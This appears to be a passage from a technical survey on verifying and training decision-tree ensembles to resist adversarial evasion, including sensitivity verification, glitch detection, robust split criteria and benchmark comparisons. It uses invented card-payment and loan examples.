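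In this example the smoothed classifier never reaches 50%, so no attack can make it raise a false alarm, but it also misses every fraudulent payment in the range. More noise gives larger certificates but removes more of the narrow patterns on which accuracy may depend. A separate limitation is that an ensemble of stumps only adds up evidence from individual features, so it cannot represent a rule under which a large payment is suspicious on a new account but reassuring on an old one. A tree can represent that rule with two levels of tests.

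## Can anything be proved for all inputs at once?

A certificate covers a single input and a specified set of changes an attacker can make to it. With the two card-payment trees, a payment of 700 euros from a new account stays flagged after any cut of less than 200 euros. The certificate for that payment does not show that a payment of 510 euros from the same account is no longer flagged after a cut of ten euros. The share of test inputs that are certified estimates the share among future inputs from the same source, but this estimate can fail in practice because attackers choose their own inputs and patterns of fraud change.

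In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test called resilience. A classifier is resilient on a test input if it withstands attacks on that input and on nearby inputs that might have been in the test set instead. Suppose the attacker can cut a payment by up to 20 euros, and "nearby" means within 15 euros. The classifier is robust on a payment of 530 euros from a new account, because a cut to 510 doesn't change the prediction. It is not resilient there, because a nearby payment of 515 can be cut to 495, which does change the prediction. In this simple case, checking resilience is the same as certifying against cuts of 35 euros. For trees, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues first find, without using any data, parts of the input space where no allowed change alters the prediction, then combine this with ordinary verification of the test inputs.

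Resilience still starts from test inputs. Certifying every possible input to the same distance is impossible when features are continuous, because a classifier that uses both labels must have a boundary somewhere, and inputs beside it can always cross. Properties that hold for all inputs therefore have to be more specific:

- **Insensitivity:** two inputs that differ only in certain chosen features always get the same decision. A classifier that violates this is sensitive to those features.
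- **Monotonicity:** raising a certain feature never lowers the score, or never raises it.
- **Bounded change:** altering certain features never moves the score by more than a fixed amount.

The card-payment ensemble is sensitive to account age, since a payment of 600 euros scores +1.5 on a new account and −1 on an old one. It is monotone in both features, meaning that a larger payment never lowers the score and an older account never raises it. Changing the age alone moves the score by at most 2.5.

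### Can one feature change the decision?

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding whether an ensemble is sensitive to a set of features F. An ensemble is sensitive to F if changing only the features in F, by any amount, can change its decision. If F contains a protected attribute such as sex, a pair of inputs that differ only in F but receive different decisions is evidence of discrimination. If F contains features that an attacker can easily change, such a pair shows a way to evade the classifier.

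A pair just on either side of the boundary may have almost the same score, so Ahmad and colleagues add a margin p. They look for inputs x and x′ that agree outside F and satisfy

σ(g(x)) ≥ 0.5 + p and σ(g(x′)) ≤ 0.5 − p

where σ is the sigmoid. With p = 0.15, one score must be at least 0.62 and the other at most −0.62. The 600-euro payment meets this condition. With p = 0.3, the scores would have to reach 1.39 and −1.39, and the card-payment ensemble would no longer count as sensitive to account age.

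The problem is NP-complete even if F contains one feature and the trees have three levels. The proof is similar to Kantchelian and colleagues' reduction from 3-SAT, in which the score is positive only if the input satisfies every clause. The new proof adds a clause that requires a new variable v to be true. The score is then always negative if v is false, and positive if v is true and the input satisfies the original clauses. The decision can therefore depend on v only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

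Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that the problem is no easier for stumps, although certificates for stumps under L∞ are easy to compute. A sum of stumps on yes-or-no features is a linear classifier, and Lowd and Meek used the term "sign witness" for a pair of inputs that differ in one feature but get different decisions. Their 2005 hardness result therefore already covers this case, and both proofs use the subset-sum problem.

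#### Searching for a pair

Ahmad and colleagues' program, SensPB, uses yes-or-no variables for the thresholds, like the exact program for evasion. It has one copy of these variables for each of the two inputs and requires the copies to be equal for every feature outside F. It passes the problem to a solver for pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are constraints on sums of yes-or-no variables with whole-number weights. SensPB therefore has to round the leaf values. It always rounds in the direction that makes a pair easier to find, so if the solver finds no pair, none exists. If the solver finds one, each score may miss the required margin by about 0.1 with the settings used in the experiments.

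The table shows average times for testing one feature of a boosted ensemble, with p = 0.15 and a limit of one hour.

| Data | Trees | Depth | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s |
| Cod-RNA (genetics) | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s |
| Random data | 200 | 6 | 16.5 s |
| IJCNN | 60 | 8 | 331 s |
| HIGGS | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s |

Some runs on the last two models reached the time limit. Veritas can also search for such pairs by maximising the difference between two outputs, but it took 198 seconds on the diabetes model and found no valid solution for HIGGS within an hour.

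An ordinary breast-cancer model was sensitive to four of its 11 features, and one trained to resist attacks was sensitive to two. The Cod-RNA model was sensitive to all eight of its features. Sensitivity to a feature is not necessarily a fault, because with no margin, a classifier that is insensitive to a feature makes the same decisions whatever that feature's value is.

#### Pairs that could occur

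A pair may also consist of inputs that nobody would encounter. Varshney and colleagues show two images that an MNIST ensemble labels 3 and 8, although both are meaningless blobs. In a more informative pair, both images look like a 3, but the ensemble labels the second an 8 after 20 pixels change.

Their program, SViM, has two ways of looking for realistic pairs. The first counts how often each feature falls into each interval in the training data, multiplies these frequencies together, and prefers pairs with a high product. This treats the features as independent, so if 30% of a bank's customers are minors and 40% have mortgages, it estimates that 12% are minors with mortgages. The second avoids this error by finding boxes that contain no training data and excluding them from the search.

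Excluding regions makes the pairs more useful for debugging or demonstrating unfairness, but it weakens a negative result. If SViM finds no pair outside the empty boxes, there may still be one inside them, and an attacker can send inputs that don't resemble the training data.

SViM is also about ten times faster than SensPB. If no test on the path to a leaf involves a feature in F, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. SViM gives the solver this fact explicitly and omits such leaves when it compares the two scores. Varshney and colleagues report results for ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, including some with more than two classes.

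### Glitches

It is often correct for a decision to change between two similar inputs. If a university admits students above a certain grade, two applicants with almost the same grade can get different decisions. It would be harder to justify rejecting applicants with grades of 8.60 and 8.70 while accepting one with 8.65. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this kind of oscillation a glitch.

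Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in a single feature, with x between the other two. The score must rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The magnitude of the glitch is

min(|g(x) − g(x⁻)|, |g(x) − g(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|

or the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points. Two stumps are enough to produce one. Suppose an applicant starts with a score of −0.2, one stump adds 0.5 for grades above 8.62, and another subtracts 0.4 for grades above 8.68.

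| Grade | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8.60 | −0.2 | Reject |
| 8.65 | +0.3 | Accept |
| 8.70 | −0.1 | Reject |

The jumps are 0.5 and 0.4, and the outer grades are 0.1 apart, so the magnitude is 0.4/0.1 = 4. Moving the outer points closer to the thresholds would raise it to almost 6.7.

A monotone classifier cannot have glitches. In a non-monotone ensemble, a glitch requires at least two thresholds on the same feature between the outer points. Chandra and colleagues state that these thresholds must belong to different trees, but a single tree that tests the feature twice can also output a low value, then a high one, then a low one. They prove that detecting glitches above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even with trees of depth 4. Their program, Vikriti, extends the exact program for evasion to three unknown inputs.

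Vikriti found glitches in almost every model tested. With a minimum magnitude of 0.001 and features scaled from 0 to 1, it found them in three of eight features of an ordinary breast-cancer model, 12 of 22 features of an IJCNN model, and 98 of 99 features of a webspam model. Many of these glitches need not be narrow or abrupt, because a magnitude of 0.001 requires a jump of only 0.001 if the outer points are a full feature range apart. The largest magnitude found was at most 0.26 in 14 of the 15 models, and 2.66 in the other. A magnitude of 0.26 could mean a jump of 0.026 across a tenth of the range.

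Some glitches do look like real errors. In another breast-cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy fell sharply and then rose again within a tiny range of one feature, the average number of concave points in the cell outlines. More concave points usually indicate a higher likelihood of cancer, and three oncologists independently confirmed that the model's behaviour was anomalous.

Chandra and colleagues also compared glitches with ordinary robustness violations near test inputs. They called a violation "anticipated" if training examples with different labels lay in the same small neighbourhood. On one MNIST model, 2,341 of 2,352 violations were anticipated, and there were no glitches. On an IJCNN model, only 35 of 258 violations were anticipated, and the search found 34 glitches. Counting every violation as a defect would therefore have been badly misleading for the first model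 and less so for the second.

### How much of the input space is sensitive?

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts an ensemble's sensitive regions, whereas a yes-or-no answer treats an ensemble with one sensitive region the same as one that is sensitive almost everywhere. A region of constant score is sensitive if changing the chosen features can move an input across at most d thresholds into another region whose score differs by more than G.

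The table of scores for the card-payment ensemble has six regions, one per cell. With G = 2 and d = 1, four of them are sensitive to account age, because changing the age alters the score by 2.5 for payments over 500 euros and not at all for smaller ones. Two regions are sensitive to the amount, because moving the amount across one threshold alters the score by more than 2 only at 500 euros on a new account. The definition concerns scores rather than decisions, so a payment over 800 euros counts as sensitive to age even though the ensemble flags it at any age.

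Naik and colleagues' program, XCount, considers each pair of allowed settings for the chosen features separately. Fixing these settings removes branches from the trees. XCount then represents the remaining score difference as a decision diagram, which is like a tree but stores identical branches only once. It uses the diagram to count the combinations of other features for which the difference exceeds G.

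The same region can turn up for several pairs, so adding the counts would overestimate the total. XCount therefore keeps a random sample of the regions it finds, removes repeats, and divides the sample size by the sampling rate. For example, 1,500 regions kept at a rate of 1 in 1,000 give an estimate of 1.5 million. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ.

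In tests with ε = δ = 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems. The best general-purpose counting program solved 721. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, much smaller than the largest that SViM can search for a single pair. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But XCount gives every region the same weight, regardless of its width or how many applicants it contains, so a model could meet the 1% limit even if most real applicants fall into sensitive regions.

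Naik and colleagues also used the count to compare models trained on the Adult census data with different L1 penalties on leaf values. Stronger penalties reduced the number of sensitive regions with almost no effect on accuracy. They interpret this as less overfitting, but part of the reduction may occur simply because the penalty shrinks the leaf values while the gap G stayed at 0.5.

### Building the properties in

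The simplest way to guarantee insensitivity to a feature is to train without it, but the model then can't use whatever information the feature carried. Training can also guarantee monotonicity. XGBoost, for example, can constrain every tree so that its output never falls as a given feature rises, which means the sum of the trees never falls either.

A classifier whose score never falls when any feature rises is a strong defence against an attacker who can only add things, as in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, because no addition can turn a blocked file into an accepted one. But such a classifier cannot treat the presence of anything as a sign that a file is legitimate. A Naive Bayes spam filter would have to ignore every word that suggests a message is legitimate. Spammers could no longer exploit those words, but the filter would lose evidence that protects legitimate mail. Chandra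 and colleagues also point out that many real relationships are not monotone, or are monotone only over part of the range.

Capping each weight in a linear classifier limits how far a bounded change to the input can move the score. Demontis and colleagues' Sec-SVM does this, and it lost little detection performance in their tests. In a tree ensemble, changing one feature can move the score by at most the difference between the highest and lowest leaf values, summed over all trees that test that feature. Only the first card-payment tree tests account age, and its leaf values range from −1 to +2, so the bound is 3, slightly above the true maximum change of 2.5. Any payment scoring above 3 would stay flagged whatever the age of the account.

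Where simple rules like these are too restrictive, a training program can alternate between learning and verification, as in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Their classifier adds up the values of logical rules, much as a tree ensemble adds up the values of its leaves. One part of the program adds rules to improve accuracy. Another searches for inputs that violate the required properties and adjusts the classifier until the verifier finds no more violations.

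Besides monotonicity and bounded change, their properties include a guarantee for confident decisions, under which an input with a high enough malicious score is still classified as malicious after the attacker changes a feature that is cheap to alter. They trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts to satisfy five properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower than that of an XGBoost model that satisfied none of them, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher. The guarantees hold for every possible account, but only for the features and changes that the properties specify, so a spammer who can afford to change the expensive features may still get through.

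## Can trees be trained to resist attack?

An ordinary tree-learning program places each threshold where it best separates the training examples, regardless of how close they are to the threshold. An invented example with six card payments shows the problem this can cause. Each payment has a single feature, which an attacker can raise or lower by up to ε = 0.1.

| Feature value | Class | Range within reach | Split at 0.50 | Split at 0.34 |
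|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Legitimate | 0.00–0.20 | Robust | Robust |
| 0.20 | Legitimate | 0.10–0.30 | Robust | Robust |
| 0.48 | Legitimate | 0.38–0.58 | Attack succeeds | Wrong even without an attack |
| 0.52 | Fraudulent | 0.42–0.62 | Attack succeeds | Robust |
| 0.55 | Fraudulent | 0.45–0.65 | Attack succeeds | Robust |
| 0.58 | Fraudulent | 0.48–0.68 | Attack succeeds | Robust |

The split at 0.50 separates the classes perfectly, so an ordinary program chooses it. But the attacker can push four of the six payments across it, which reduces robust accuracy to 33%. The split at 0.34 gets one payment wrong, but no payment is close enough to cross it, so accuracy and robust accuracy are both 83%. No classifier can have higher robust accuracy on these data, because the attacker can move the legitimate payment at 0.48 and the fraudulent one at 0.52 to the same value, 0.50, where both must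 get the same label.

### Training on attacked copies

The first defence for tree ensembles changed the training data and kept the ordinary way of choosing splits. Kantchelian and colleagues called it adversarial boosting and tested it on their task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Before building each tree, the program makes an altered copy of every training image. It uses symbolic prediction, their fast method for changing one feature at a time, to alter up to 28 of the image's 784 pixels so that the current ensemble does as badly as possible on it. That is too few pixels to make a 2 look like a 6, so each copy keeps its original label. The program then fits the next tree to the originals and the copies together. With new copies in each of 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images, but never more than 24,000 images at a time.

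This procedure minimises the average loss on the originals and the copies. It does not minimise the worst-case loss or an upper bound on it, because the fast attack may miss the most damaging change.

Kantchelian and colleagues had to increase the tree depth from 4 to 6 to get an acceptable error rate. The hardened ensemble misclassified 0.20% of test images, compared with 0.25% for the original. Under L0, it was harder to evade than the Gaussian support vector machine, the most robust model in their benchmark. But under L1, L2 and L∞, it was easier to evade than the original ensemble.

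The deterioration under L1, L2 and L∞ is better established than the improvement under L0. The exact program had not finished after a day on the hardened ensemble, so the reported distances come from the best attacks it found within an hour. A longer search could only shorten these distances, which would worsen the results under the first three norms and might reduce the gain under L0.

One likely reason is that an L0 attacker can set a changed pixel to any value. A threshold of 0.01 is then no easier to cross than one of 0.5, so training against this attacker does not discourage thresholds close to the data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest another reason in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Each set of altered copies affects only the trees built afterwards, so the early trees, which were trained on few attacks, remain weak points in the ensemble. Training a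 neural network on attacked inputs, by contrast, can keep adjusting the whole model. But weak early trees alone would not explain why the method helped under L0 and did harm under the other distances.

### Scoring a split after the attacker has moved

Chen and colleagues change the way the program chooses splits. An ordinary program picks the feature j and threshold η with the highest score S, which measures how well the split separates the classes. Theirs picks the split with the highest score after the worst allowed movement of the training examples:

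maximise over j, η: min over shifts of at most ε of S(j, η, shifted examples)

Only examples within ε of a split's threshold can be moved across it. If there are k of them, the attacker has 2ᵏ options, and finding the one that gives the split the lowest score is NP-hard in general. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the score in only four cases and use the lowest. The table shows this method applied to the six payments, with information gain as the score. Information gain measures, in bits, how much a split reduces uncertainty about the class.

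| What the payments within 0.1 of the threshold do | Split at 0.50 | Split at 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay where they are | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| All go right | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| All go left | 0 | 0.46 |
| All change sides | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.46 |

The best threshold is 0.50 under the ordinary criterion and 0.34 under the robust one. Checking four cases adds only a constant amount of work per threshold, so Chen and colleagues could build the method into XGBoost. For single trees with information gain, they use a slower approximation, which looks for the movement of examples that makes the class proportions on the two sides as equal as possible. With d features and n examples at a node, choosing one split this way takes time proportional to dn².

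*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) points out that the four cases can miss the worst case. Suppose a node holds four legitimate and four fraudulent payments. Two legitimate payments are far to the left of the threshold, and two fraudulent ones are far to the right. The other four, two of each class, are just to the left. The information gain is 0.31 in all four cases. But if the attacker moves only the two nearby legitimate payments across the threshold, each side has two of each class and the gain is zero. The criterion therefore neither computes the worst case exactly nor guarantees a bound on it.

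Chen and colleagues measured its effect by the average minimal evasion distance under L∞, which they calculated with the exact program.

| Dataset | Evasion distance: ordinary → robust | Accuracy: ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.201 → 0.406 | 96.4% → 97.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.047 → 0.114 | 77.3% → 78.6% |
| Cod-RNA | 0.034 → 0.054 | 96.5% → 88.0% |
| IJCNN | 0.031 → 0.037 | 98.0% → 95.9% |
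| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.064 → 0.315 | 99.8% → 99.7% |

The digits improved most, probably because most of their pixels are close to black or white, so a threshold in the middle separates them as well as one near zero. On Cod-RNA and IJCNN the gain was much smaller and accuracy fell. Some robust ensembles needed deeper trees than the ordinary ones to reach similar accuracy. Making ordinary trees shallower did not give the same protection. On MNIST, ordinary ensembles were much easier to evade than robust ones at every depth tested.

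GROOT, which Vos and Verwer published in 2021, finds the best single split against the attacker without relying on four sample cases. According to Gerlach and colleagues, it still adds only constant time per candidate split. This is possible because a score such as information gain depends only on how many examples of each class end up on each side. As the program moves a threshold along the sorted values, it can update the number of movable examples in each class instead of considering them one by one. However, a tree built from the best single splits is not necessarily the most robust tree.

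### When a later split helps the attacker

TREANT deals with the way splits affect one another. Calzavara and colleagues minimise the loss under attack, which is the total loss when the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to every training example. For a given split, they sort the examples into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. If the left leaf predicts a and the right leaf predicts b, the loss under attack is

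Σ(always left) ℓ(a, y) + Σ(always right) ℓ(b, y) + Σ(either way) max(ℓ(a, y), ℓ(b, y))

where ℓ is the loss on one example with correct value y. For the usual loss functions this expression is convex in a and b, so a numerical solver can find the best predictions without listing all the attacker's options.

An example from Calzavara and colleagues shows why this is not enough. Seven training examples have the target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the loss is the squared error. An ordinary split puts the first three on the left and predicts −1 for them, and puts the other four on the right and predicts 2. The loss is 2, but an attacker can raise it to 5 by pushing the third example to the right. If training accounts for this attack and sets the predictions to −1.5 and 1.6 instead, the loss under attack is 3.7.

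Next, the program splits the right leaf on a feature that the attacker cannot change. It assumes that the third example is on the right and gives the two new leaves the predictions 1 and 2. But the attacker now does more damage by leaving the third example on the left, where the prediction of −1.5 is further from the example's correct value of 0. The loss under attack rises to 3.75, so the extra split makes the tree slightly worse.

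TREANT prevents this with a condition called attack invariance. Whenever the program replaces a leaf with a new split, the path it had assumed for each attacked example must remain one of the attacker's best options. Here, the third example's error on the right must be at least 2.25, its error on the left, so the new leaf it reaches must predict at least 1.5. With predictions of 1.5 and 2, the loss under attack falls to 3.0. The program passes such constraints down as the tree grows.

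Each step therefore minimises the loss under attack exactly, within the constraints and apart from numerical error, but the tree as a whole is still built greedily. The guarantee also covers only individual trees, whereas Calzavara and colleagues combine TREANT trees in a random forest, building each one independently. TREANT is slow because it solves a numerical problem for every candidate threshold.

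They tested it on three tabular datasets with attackers who could make only certain changes, such as a small increase in reported working hours, within a total budget. They searched exhaustively for the most damaging attack on each test input. The next table shows the area under the ROC curve at the largest budget. This area is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

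| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Four-case split criterion | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Under the same attacks, TREANT's accuracy was 84.2%, 72.8% and 80.9%, compared with 78.8%, 67.7% and 77.7% for adversarial boosting. Accuracy understates the difference on the credit data, where always choosing the larger class would give 78% accuracy. TREANT forests lost little performance when not under attack, and training them against a much smaller attack budget than the attacker actually had still gave nearly the best results.

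Calzavara and colleagues attribute the poor results of the four-case criterion to the cases it leaves out and to its lack of attack invariance. The threat model may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues designed the criterion for an attacker who can move every feature a little in both directions. In these tests, many of the changes could go in only one direction, and all of them drew on the same budget.

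### Boosting with a guarantee

Andriushchenko and Hein train boosted ensembles to minimise the worst-case exponential loss under L∞:

Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ + δ))

For stumps, this loss can be calculated exactly with the same per-feature sums used for certificates. The loss is also convex in a new stump's two output values, so the program can find the best stump to add.

On the six payments, the worst-case loss without any split is at least 6. The best stump with a threshold at 0.50 doesn't improve on this, because it gives the same output on both sides. With a threshold at 0.34, the loss can fall to about 3.5. All thresholds between 0.30 and 0.42 are equally good, so the program uses the midpoint, 0.36. For n training examples and T stumps, adding one stump takes time proportional to n²T log T per feature.

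For deeper trees, where the exact calculation is NP-hard, Andriushchenko and Hein minimise the crude upper bound that treats each tree separately. They build each tree greedily and then prune it, so that every new tree is certain to lower the bound on the training loss. Training time grows as n² in the worst case, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

They compared this method with ordinary boosting, the four-case split criterion, and a form of adversarial training in which attacked copies made up half the training data. All trees had depth 4. They measured robust accuracy with the exact program. Each cell gives accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent.

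| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Four-case criterion | Provable boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3 / 19.0 | 100 / 73.0 | 99.3 / 86.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3 / 44.8 | 73.4 / 53.2 | 77.9 / 59.7 | 72.7 / 64.3 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.025 | 96.6 / 62.4 | 89.1 / 75.2 | 89.8 / 75.8 | 93.1 / 78.7 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.6 / 10.4 | 97.7 / 84.9 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 99.3 / 96.2 |
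| Fashion-MNIST, two kinds of shoe | 0.1 | 98.3 / 0.2 | 94.5 / 85.9 | 96.9 / 86.8 | 96.4 / 92.0 |
| Road signs, 30 or 70 | 0.031 | 85.8 / 68.6 | 83.8 / 73.3 | 88.5 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 79.1 |
| Road signs, 100 or roadworks | 0.031 | 99.1 / 94.0 | 99.0 / 91.6 | 98.5 / 90.3 | 97.4 / 95.3 |

Provable boosting was the most robust method on all seven datasets in the table and on an eighth that the table omits. On the last pair of road signs, both other defences made the ensemble less robust than ordinary training did. The four-case criterion beat adversarial training on six of the eight datasets but usually did worse than adversarial boosting in the TREANT experiments, so its ranking depends on the threat model.

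For ensembles trained to minimise the upper bound, the robust accuracy it guaranteed was at most half a percentage point below the exact value. For ordinary ensembles, the gap was up to ten points. With stumps, training on the bound gave about the same robust accuracy as training on the exact loss and took about a quarter of the time.

The thresholds also moved as expected. In the ensemble that distinguishes 2s from 6s, almost all of them were between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing a black or white pixel by up to 0.3 could not move it across them. Both the ordinary and the adversarially trained ensembles had many thresholds close to 0 or 1, so training on attacked copies had not removed this weakness.

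On the full ten-digit MNIST task with ε = 0.3, provable boosting reached 97.3% accuracy and 87.5% robust accuracy. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, it reached only 41.5% accuracy and 25.3% robust accuracy. In Andriushchenko and Hein's 2019 comparison, the best convolutional networks with guarantees had certified robust accuracies of 92.0% on MNIST and 32.0% on CIFAR-10.

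### Optimal trees, new labels and detectors

A program can also choose all of a tree's splits together instead of one after another. Andriushchenko and Hein note that finding the best ordinary tree is already NP-complete, although mixed-integer solvers can handle problems of moderate size. For a robust tree, the solver would minimise the number of training examples that an attacker can cause the tree to misclassify. If the solver finishes, the solution is optimal for the training data, but Gerlach and colleagues warn that exact training can become infeasible. FPRDT, a method from 2022, minimises the same count while building the tree step by step, and takes time proportional to about n log n for n training examples.

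Changing only the leaf labels of a finished tree, and keeping its thresholds, takes less work. Suppose a tree has thresholds at 0.34 and 0.50, and labels its first two leaves legitimate and its third fraudulent. It classifies all six payments correctly, but its robust accuracy is 33%. Relabelling the middle leaf as fraudulent raises this to 83%, the same as a single split at 0.34.

For a single tree, a program can find the best leaf labels in polynomial time. Two examples of different classes conflict if the attacker can move both into the same leaf, because the tree will then misclassify at least one of them. Every conflict is between one class and the other, so standard matching algorithms can find the largest set of examples without a conflict. Relabelling cannot help if the thresholds are in the wrong places. A tree whose only threshold is at 0.50 can classify at most half of the six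 payments correctly under attack, which it does by giving both leaves the same label.

Another approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered inputs. Gerlach and colleagues cite detection rates of up to 98% on tabular data and above 80% on images, with few false positives. They do not report how these detectors perform against an attacker who knows about them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods for neural networks, so a high detection rate against ordinary attacks is weak evidence of protection.

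### What robust training costs in time

Most of these comparisons trained each model for the budget that the attacker later used, and several were run by the inventors of one of the methods. Gerlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study measured how verification time grows with forest size, also compared eight training methods on equal terms.

They used six datasets and limited the largest to 10,000 examples. For each, they set the L∞ budget by the same search as in their verification tests, aiming for an evasion rate of about 10% against an ordinary forest. The budgets ranged from 0.00015 for card fraud to 0.06 for German credit data. They then tuned each method's settings, including the ε used in training, for both accuracy and robust accuracy. Each method had 48 hours per dataset on one processor core for tuning, training and verification. They repeated the experiment seven times and verified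 the models with the exact program.

The table gives the median robust accuracy in per cent and the range of median training times across the datasets. A dash means the method has no result, usually because it ran out of time.

| Method | Wine | Ionosphere | German credit | Adult | Malware | Card fraud | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 86 | 83 | 70 | 84 | 41 | 10 | 0.04–0.6 s |
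| Ordinary boosting | 84 | 80 | 66 | 81 | 45 | 3 | 0.1–2 s |
| Forest trained with random noise | 84 | 88 | 50 | – | – | – | 0.1–2 s |
| GROOT forest | 86 | 92 | 69 | 84 | 58 | 76 | 0.4–3 s |
| Forest, four-case criterion | 88 | 88 | 71 | 85 | 57 | 73 | 0.2–4 s |
| Boosting, four-case criterion | 87 | 80 | 70 | 85 | 46 | 41 | 0.2–14 s |
| TREANT forest | 77 | 88 | 66 | – | – | – | 539–2,905 s |
| Provable boosting | 83 | 90 | 72 | 85 | 60 | 78 | 11–2,823 s |

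Tuning made ordinary forests look much better than in earlier studies. On the wine, German credit and Adult data, they were within two points of the best robust method. But robust training made a large difference on the malware and fraud data. GROOT and the forests with the four-case criterion achieved most of this improvement with a few seconds of training. Provable boosting was slightly more robust but took hundreds of times longer to train.

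The attack budget for the fraud dataset was meant to let an attacker evade an ordinary forest on about 10% of correctly classified inputs. In the final comparison, however, the forest's accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, an evasion rate of about 87%. This gap is unexplained, but the forests for setting the budget and for the final comparison were tuned separately, so robustness on this dataset may depend heavily on the settings. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the larger class, and suspect that some of their boosted models did so.

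Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. On each dataset, the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Boosted ensembles were usually easier to verify than forests. Verification took 10 to 100 times longer than training for GROOT and for forests with the four-case criterion, but only about a tenth as long as training for provable boosting. On Ionosphere, verifying a TREANT forest took as little as a thousandth of the time needed to train it.

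These differences may come partly from model size, because tuning gave each method its own number of trees and depth, and verification time rises steeply with both. The tuning program also has to verify every candidate model during training. Gerlach and colleagues found that the search for a suitable budget needed only a tenth of the trees, which made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. The depth had to stay close to the final model's, because deeper forests were often easier to evade.

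### Lost accuracy and other distances

The accuracy lost to robust training depends on how many examples of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, like the payments at 0.48 and 0.52. Provable boosting lost 0.3 percentage points on the 2s and 6s but 3.5 on Cod-RNA and 4.6 on diabetes, although ε was at least six times as large for the digits. Andriushchenko and Hein found that accuracy fell consistently as ε increased, apart from a slight gain on the shoes. Gerlach and colleagues, who used smaller values of ε and joint tuning, found no method clearly more accurate than the others when not under attack.

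Protection under L∞ carries over to L1 and L2 at the same numerical budget. The largest single change is never greater than the Euclidean length of all the changes, which is never greater than the sum of their sizes, so any change within an L1 or L2 budget of ε is also within an L∞ budget of ε. Chen and colleagues' measurements agree with this. On the ionosphere data, their L∞ criterion raised a single tree's average evasion distance from 0.127 to 0.358 under L1 and from 0.106 to 0.358 under L2. But the guarantee doesn't extend beyond ε, and an attacker limited by L1 or L2 often has a larger budget than one limited by L∞.

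Robustness does not transfer between L∞ and L0 attacks. An L0 attacker can change one feature by any amount, so moving thresholds away from the data does not stop them, as Wang and colleagues found with stump ensembles trained to resist L∞ attacks. Conversely, adversarial boosting against L0 attacks left the ensemble more vulnerable to small changes spread over many pixels. A defender who expects both kinds of attack has to train and test for both.

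## Do the attacks work on real files, transactions and network traffic?

Most attacks on classifiers alter a feature vector, the list of numbers a classifier receives. A real attacker has to alter the file, payment or network connection from which software calculates those numbers. Some vectors don't match any possible object, so an attack that succeeds on the vector may be useless in practice. The altered object must also still serve its purpose. Malware, for example, must still run and do its damage. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* calls this requirement preserved semantics, and adds that the object must look plausible.

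### A loan application that cannot exist

Suppose a tree ensemble refuses a loan application, and an attack on the feature vector finds a version that it accepts:

| Field | Original | Altered | Why the altered value is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly salary | €2,500 | €2,500 | |
| Other monthly income | €400 | €400 | |
| Total monthly income | €2,900 | €3,100 | Salary and other income add up to €2,900 |
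| Monthly debt payments | €870 | €870 | |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 30% | 26% | €870 is 28% of €3,100 |
| Permanent job / temporary job | 1 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.6 | The form accepts only one type of job |

The lender's software calculates the total and the share, so the applicant cannot set them separately. An applicant who overstates other income by €200 gets a total of €3,100 and a share of 28%. If the ensemble accepts only shares below 27%, it still rejects the application, and the applicant would have to overstate other income by at least €323.

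Links between features can also help an attacker. A false figure for other income changes three features at once, so an attack limited to changing one feature could not include this change.

The fields an applicant can change depend on what the lender checks. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) lists self-reported income and repayment amounts as fields that customers can manipulate, and date of birth and account age as fields they cannot. In Baviskar's test on credit data, a one-step gradient attack lowered a neural network's area under the ROC curve from 0.735 to 0.658. The test did not include trees, and Baviskar describes the step that removes implausible changes as optional.

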